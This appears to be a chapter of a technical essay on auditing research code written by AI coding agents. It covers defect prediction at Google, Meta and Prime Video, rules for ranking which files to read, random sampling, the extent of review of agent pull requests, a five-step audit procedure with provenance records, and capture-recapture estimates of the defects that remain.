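A model can predict defects well without helping developers. Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) tested this at Google in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* They first showed volunteer developers the files chosen by two versions of FixCache and by a ranking based on past bug fixes. According to a review of the study by Peters (2013), the developers wanted to see why a file was on the list, cared most about files that were causing problems now, and wanted warnings they could act on. The researchers improved the ranking to meet the first two wishes but not the third. After deploying it across Google, they found no identifiable change in how developers behaved.

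Google later switched the tool off. The person who had announced it, quoted by Boyter (2015) in *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm*, explained that the tool did not show where in a file the bug might be, and that developers were frustrated because a file could stay on the list after they had fixed it. The same person thought automated uses, such as deciding which tests to run first, were more promising.

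This failure matters less for audits. Developers can't do much with a warning that their file is probably buggy, but an auditor can respond by reading the file.

Later systems have mostly used predictions to decide automatically what happens to a change. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes models at Meta that estimate how likely a change is to cause a severe fault for users, so that the company can hold back the riskiest changes. Meta now also uses these scores to let some low-risk changes through without human review, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, including many that AI wrote. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system selects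 changes that are likely to be safe, so the comparison doesn't show how many faults human reviewers would have caught.

Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Per change, that is six times better than chance. But if the flagged changes contained 40% of the changed lines, the score would be only 1.5 times better than chance per line.

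Models like these can work without a long history. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes one at Prime Video that uses only the content of each change, because the history of the company's services quickly goes out of date. On data from 2024, it had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.79, but Prime Video had not yet tried it during live events.

Because the systems at Meta and Prime Video learn from incidents, their scores probably wouldn't pick out the silent errors in research code.

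*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used features such as file types and change size to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would take the most effort to review. The 20% ranked highest included 69% of those pull requests. This ranking could help a team plan its time, but a change that takes a lot of effort to review isn't necessarily defective.

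### Comparing the rules

Each view of where defects come from suggests a different place to start. The last column of the table shows whether starting there would lead an auditor to the data leak in the battery program, where the leader's script normalised the data before splitting it.

| What to read first | What the auditor needs | Leads to the battery leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Files with many contributors | A record of who, or which session, made each change | No, each file had one author |
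| Large and recently changed files | An ordinary version history | Only by chance |
| Interfaces between sessions | A record of which session wrote what | Yes |
| Files that feed the headline result | A way to trace the result back through the code | Yes |

The number of contributors is a much less useful guide to which files to read first when reading time is taken into account. Kamei and colleagues found that changes to files more developers had worked on were more likely to be defective in three of their five commercial projects, but less likely in two of the six open-source projects. When they predicted risk per line in the open-source projects, more developers was associated with lower risk. They think ownership may explain the difference between commercial and open-source projects, because companies more often give code an explicit owner.

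Size is a poor reason to read a file early, because a long file takes more time to read and must contain more defects to justify that time. Change history is a better guide. Kamei, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Revisiting common bug prediction findings using effort-aware models*, found that measures of change history outperformed measures of the code itself by a factor of 2.6 when effort was taken into account. History also accounts for part of the difference between agents' and people's code. However, if a team of agents wrote the whole project in two days, every file is recent, so the auditor would have to rely on how often each file changed or how much of it was rewritten.

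To check interfaces, an auditor finds each function that one session wrote and another calls, and reads it together with the lines that call it. This is usually far less code than the two full files. Checking shared data also requires a search. In the cached-prices example, the auditor would have to find every place that writes a price and check that it clears the cache. No effort-aware study seems to have measured how many defects this method finds per hour. It probably finds fewer in a mature project like Django than in a new one.

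The argument for starting with the headline result is that some defects matter more than others. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight, but a bug in the script that computes a paper's main number does more harm than one that misplaces a label on a chart. An auditor can add this to the priority formula:

priority = chance of a defect × harm if there is one / time to read

Suppose a 150-line scoring script has a 10% chance of containing a defect, and any defect in it would change the headline result. A 500-line file of shared helper functions has a 60% chance, but only one in ten of its possible defects would change the result. The chance of finding an error that matters is then 6.7% per 100 lines in the script and 1.2% in the shared file, so auditors should read the script first, even though the shared file is six times as likely to contain a defect. These probabilities are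 invented, and a real auditor would have to guess them, but the order would stay the same even if the guesses were off by a factor of five.

Human peer reviewers may not read such code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One AI reviewer had found a possible error in a paper's analysis code. A scientist commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were basically wrong.

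To apply this rule, the auditor starts from the number in the paper, finds the script that printed it, and follows the data back through every function that changed it. In the battery program, this leads to the leader's script, the splitting function and the normalising function, and the auditor sees them in the order they run. The method can miss a step that should be on the path but isn't, such as a filter for faulty sensors that no script calls.

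For research code, the best starting point is therefore the headline result, followed by the interfaces along its path. The auditor can rank the remaining files by how much they have changed relative to their length. Kamei and colleagues found that this measure was among the most important signs of risk in both open-source and commercial projects, at least before they accounted for reading effort. When files have similar lengths and histories, the auditor can rank them by number of contributors.

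### A random sample

Even well-chosen files can't show how many defects the whole project has. In the invented project, the eight shared files have seven defects in 4,000 lines. An auditor who assumed the same rate elsewhere would expect 35 defects in the project, but there are 20. If the eight files had been clean, the auditor would have learned little about the other 92.

Only files picked at random give an unbiased estimate of the defect rate, so the auditor should set aside some time to read them. If the auditor reads six of the eight shared files and uses the last 1,000 lines of reading for files picked at random from the rest, the expected number of defects found falls only from seven to about six. If the random files have as many defects per line as the chosen ones, the selection rule isn't helping.

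A random sample can be informative even if it contains no defects. If a share p of all files is defective, the chance that n random files are all clean is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. If 60 random files have no defects, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the project's files are defective.

Sixty files is a lot to read. At the invented project's average of 200 lines, they would take 12,000 lines, three times the auditor's whole budget. The 1,000 lines set aside above would cover only about five files, and five clean files are compatible with up to 45% of files being defective. (The rule of three is too rough for samples this small, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

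An auditor can learn more in the same time by sampling functions instead of files. Fifty random functions of 20 lines each also total 1,000 lines, and if none is defective, then probably fewer than about 6% of all the project's functions are. A project with 1,000 functions could still have nearly 60 defective ones. An auditor who reads functions in isolation will also miss many faults that depend on how the functions work together.

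All of these limits assume that the reviewer would notice any defect in the sample, but reviewers often miss errors. If the reviewer would spot the defect in a share s of defective files, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites one benchmark in which single AI tools found 20% to 32% of the known problems in code, and another in which the best tool found 73% to 77%. With 60 clean files, the limit is about 7% for a reviewer who would spot 75% of defective files and 20% for one who would spot 25%.

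## Who should review the code, and what should they check?

An audit adds most when nobody has read the code carefully before. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, another 23% had been reviewed only by agents, and 16% had a recorded review by a person. The share without a recorded human review is therefore 84%, not the 61.4% that *Who Finishes the Job?* cites. The records leave out people who approved a change without commenting, and a bare "thanks" counts as a review.

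People don't seem to neglect agents' pull requests more than human ones. In projects with both, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But their comments on agents' pull requests were more often instructions to an agent, for example to fix a style error (26%, compared with under 2% on human pull requests).

Human review of agents' work has since become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had started the agent; the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent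 review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

Companies report a similar mixture. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so agents' reviews often supplement human ones. The human reviews may not be very thorough, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail.

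The best data from companies are in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), which compares firms that adopted coding agents at different times. After adoption, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports figures from the paper's November version, which covers 655 firms. The time from submitting a change to its approval rose by 56.1%, while the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

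This suggests that review at these firms still works, but slowly. Woodruff points out that these firms may be more disciplined than most, since they all pay for engineering analytics. Bug reports would also miss most silent errors in research code.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found the opposite trend. In 103 repositories, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers began working with agents. Reviews changed in the same way in repositories without agents, so agents were probably not the cause.

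Auditors can't judge a change by how much review it had. Overall, in *Who Finishes the Job?*, agents' merges that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within a single project, though, merges with more review activity were more likely to need a fix, perhaps because difficult changes attract more comments.

### A procedure in five steps

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but not the whole sequence.

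| Step | Main cost | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the provenance record | Small if the team logged its sessions, but often impossible afterwards | Tests, in which auditors with full records found many more planted errors |
| 2. List the interfaces between sessions | Reading each place where one session's code relies on another's | Tests show that faults occur there, but only reasoning suggests that a list will find them |
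| 3. Test the merged code and each part | Mostly computer time | Tests |
| 4. Recompute the main result independently | Writing and running a second analysis | Partly tests |
| 5. Make one reviewer responsible for each module | Time of the few people who know the code | Mostly reasoning |

An auditor who can't do all five for the whole project can do them only for the code that produces the headline result.

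### Step 1: the provenance record

The Ethereum Foundation's security team uses groups of agents to look for bugs. In *The triage is the product* (2026), Baxevanis explains that the team records what produced each piece of work, the context it had, and the version of the code it used, so that someone can rerun a finding months later. For an audit of research code, a fuller record would have these entries.

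| Entry | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each session's model and version, and the person who started it | Count the sessions and see which ones share a model |
| Instructions, including messages from other agents | Check whether the session had the full specification |
| Files and notes the session opened, with their versions | Find sessions that worked from outdated code |
| Lines the session changed | Find the interfaces between sessions |
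| Commands, tests and experiments, with their results | Find experiments that the paper leaves out |
| Data, settings and random seed behind each result | Rerun the result |
| Review findings, including rejected ones | Check what the reviewers dismissed |

The file versions are easy to leave out of the record. In the cached-prices example, they would show that agent B had read the version of the pricing code from before agent A added the cache. A program could search the record for every case where a session relied on a file that another session had changed in the meantime.

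Existing formats cover parts of this. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, has general terms for the activity that produced a file, what the activity used and who was responsible. SLSA, a security framework, describes how to record where a software package came from and how it was built. Agent Trace, a draft format from the coding company Cursor, links ranges of lines to the model and conversation that produced them. Whichever format a team uses, the agents' software has to log what each session reads.

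Auditors can seldom reconstruct the record of agent sessions from Git, which often doesn't name the agent. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that many open-source projects now require contributors to disclose AI help, but a note that an agent helped doesn't show how many sessions there were or what the agent had read in each.

Without a record of which session wrote which module, the safest assumption is that each module came from a different session and that no session had information about the others. The auditor then has more interfaces to check, but won't skip one just because the history shows a single name.

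### Step 2: the interfaces

For each interface, the auditor writes down what one piece of code provides and what the other assumes, including units, missing values and the order of calls. Ten sessions form 45 pairs, but the auditor only needs to do this for pairs whose code shares a function or data. A program can find most of the calls, but someone usually has to read the code to find the assumptions.

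In the battery program, the entry for session B's function would record that each value it returns depends on every row it received. The entry for the leader's script would record that it calls this function before it separates the training set from the test set. A reviewer would need to read both entries to see the leak, because neither describes an error by itself.

Agents may need help with this kind of fault. Baxevanis reports that a single session is bad at finding bugs caused by valid steps taken in the wrong order. His team therefore lets agents suggest sequences to try and runs them in a separate test program. This is one team's experience, without published figures.

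The auditor can turn an entry into a test. For the battery program, the auditor can change the hours of one test battery from 50 to 500 and run the program until training starts. If any value in the training set changes, information from the test set has leaked into it. The auditor doesn't need to know what accuracy the program should report.

### Step 3: the merged code and its parts

The auditor runs the same tests on each session's changes alone and then on the changes combined, as Xia's team did. With ten sessions, testing every pair would take 45 runs, but testing each session alone and then all of them together takes 11. The auditor needs to test smaller combinations only if the full one has new failures. This works when the sessions started from the same code. If the sessions ran one after another, the auditor can run the tests after each merge.

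This step misses anything the tests don't cover, such as the outdated price, so the tests from step 2 should be part of it.

When a reviewer reports a fault, the auditor should ask for a short program that demonstrates it. On Baxevanis's team, a suspected bug doesn't count as a finding until such a program runs for someone who didn't write it. The rule mostly exposes false alarms, such as crashes that occur only in a version built for debugging or that need an internal value no real input could produce. In research code, the demonstration should likewise use the data and settings behind the published result.

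### Step 4: the main result

Someone who hasn't read the team's code recomputes the headline number from the raw data. In the battery example, a second program that split the data before normalising it would report 80% instead of 90%. The auditor could then compare the two programs' outputs stage by stage. The raw tables would match but the scaled training values would differ, so the fault must lie between those two points.

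Agreement between the programs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because independently written programs often share mistakes, as the experiments with students and coding agents showed. If the second programmer follows the team's plan, and the plan says to normalise the data and then split it, both programs will report 90%. The second programmer would do better to start from the research question, such as how accurately the program would predict failures in batteries it was not trained on.

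This step probably takes the longest. If training takes weeks, the auditor can repeat the whole analysis on a small part of the data. Recalculating the accuracy from saved predictions is much faster and would expose a bug in the scoring script, but it would not reveal the battery leak, because the leak affects the predictions themselves.

The evidence for this step is indirect. The language model in Dong's experiment caught most of the wrong numbers, usually by working out the right answer, but those programs were small, and recomputing a large study is harder.

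### Step 5: one responsible reviewer

When several people review a module, each may assume that somebody else has checked the difficult part. The survey that Kerner describes asked who is accountable if one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. An audit should name one accountable person for each module in advance. That person decides which reported faults are real and can say which parts nobody has checked.

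Interfaces need a reviewer too, since they lie between modules. A simple rule is to assign each interface to the reviewer of the code that relies on it. The leader's script relies on both functions in the battery program, so the script's reviewer would have to check the order in which it calls them.

The reviewer should ideally know the module already, from writing or reviewing earlier changes to it. This seems to be normal at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and would have done 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. But if agents wrote a module last week, there may be nobody who knows it, and the reviewer then has to spend time learning it.

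No experiment in these sources compares audits with and without a responsible reviewer. The nearest evidence is from Paliskara and colleagues, who found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. Auditing is a different task, so the main reason to name a responsible reviewer is that somebody must be able to answer for the result.

### People, the same model or another model

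Models can read far more code than people can, so they are better suited to a broad search. But Baxevanis writes that most of the bugs agents suggest are wrong, duplicates or out of scope, and that the team spends much more effort sorting them than finding them. A person makes the final decision on each one.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only review agents had examined and 68.4% of those that only people had. This doesn't necessarily mean that human reviewers are better, because projects may assign people to the changes they want most, and a merge doesn't show that the reviewer found the bugs. The study's data on comments are more informative. It examined 98 closed, unmerged pull requests that only agents had reviewed, and in 60% of them, no more than 30% of the agents' comments were useful.

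A fresh session of the model that wrote the code is still worth using as a reviewer, because two runs of the same model can find different defects. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a test in which the security firm Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most models, the three runs together found substantially more of the vulnerabilities than a single run did.

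Repeating a review with the same model won't catch a mistake that every copy makes. In one experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a Git branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A model from another vendor is the better choice for a second review because it should share fewer mistakes with the model that wrote the code and may cost no more. The tests by Hossain's team showed that such a reviewer still isn't fully independent.

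Anthropic also compared coordinated agents with agents working separately. The 45 coordinated agents shared a forum, searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and reviewed each other's findings. The separate agents each searched their own section of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate ones found 21.

Most of this difference has little to do with coordination. The coordinated agents used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of their findings were outside the core directories that the separate agents were restricted to. Within those directories, both arrangements found vulnerabilities at about the same rate per token. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both, and the separate agents found nine that the much larger group missed. An auditor could use both arrangements, assigning some agents to particular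 modules and letting others follow suspicions across the codebase.

All reviewers should keep a list of the findings they reject. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that a review system's reported error rate usually covers only the findings it kept. Suppose a model suggests 100 faults and a filter keeps 30, of which 27 are real. The reported error rate is 10%. If nine of the 70 rejected suggestions were also real, the filter has discarded a quarter of the real faults, but the reported error rate is still 10%. Reviewers can estimate this loss by checking a random sample of the rejected suggestions.

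### Estimating how many defects remain

When two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects, reviewer B finds 10, and six are the same. B found half of A's defects. If B is equally good at finding the rest, B's 10 defects are half of all the defects, so there are about 20. In general, the estimate is

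defects found by A × defects found by B / defects found by both,

which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different defects, so about four remain. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes, the method needs only these totals and not the files in which the defects were.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. It would be 24 with five shared defects instead of six, and 17 with seven.

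A bigger problem is that reviewers often miss the same things. If the code has 40 defects and neither reviewer can recognise 20 of them, A might find 12 of the other 20 and B might find 10. If their findings among those 20 are independent, they will share about 12 × 10 / 20 = 6. These are the same three numbers as before, so the estimate is again 20, half the true figure. The auditor would expect four remaining defects when there are 24.

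Shared blind spots don't have to be this complete to cause trouble. Let p and q be the average chances that A and B find a defect. Let c be the covariance between their chances, which is positive if the defects that are easy for A also tend to be easy for B. With N defects, A finds Np on average, B finds Nq, and they share N(pq + c). Putting these into the formula gives approximately

N / (1 + c/(pq)).

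If c is zero, this equals N. In the example, p is 0.3, q is 0.25 and c is 0.075, so the estimate is 40 / 2 = 20. Two copies of one model will usually have a positive c because the same defects are easy for both to detect, and their estimate will tend to be too low.

The estimate can also be too high. If the reviewers look in different places, c is negative and they share few findings for that reason alone. For all the findings in Anthropic's experiment, the formula gives 266 × 21 / 12, or about 466 vulnerabilities. It gives about 233 if we count only the roughly 133 that the coordinated agents found in the core directories, assuming that all 12 shared ones were there. Even this figure is unreliable, because the agents used the same model, which lowers the estimate, and searched in different ways, which may raise it.

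Mistakes in matching have a similar effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in reading genetic samples lead researchers to overestimate an animal population, because the errors create "ghost" animals that are never caught again. In an audit, a false alarm or an unrecognised duplicate report inflates the defect estimate in the same way. The auditor should therefore confirm the findings and match duplicates before using the formula.

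An auditor can look for shared blind spots by planting known defects in a copy of the code. Software researchers have tested capture-recapture similarly, by putting 15 to 29 real defects back into each of four requirements documents before professionals inspected them. Suppose an auditor plants 20 defects and two reviewers find ten each. If their misses are independent, they should have about five misses in common. If they have nine in common, they probably share a blind spot, and the auditor should add a different kind of reviewer before relying on the capture-recapture estimate. Defects that the team fixed earlier in the project are good ones to plant, because invented defects may be easier to find than real ones.
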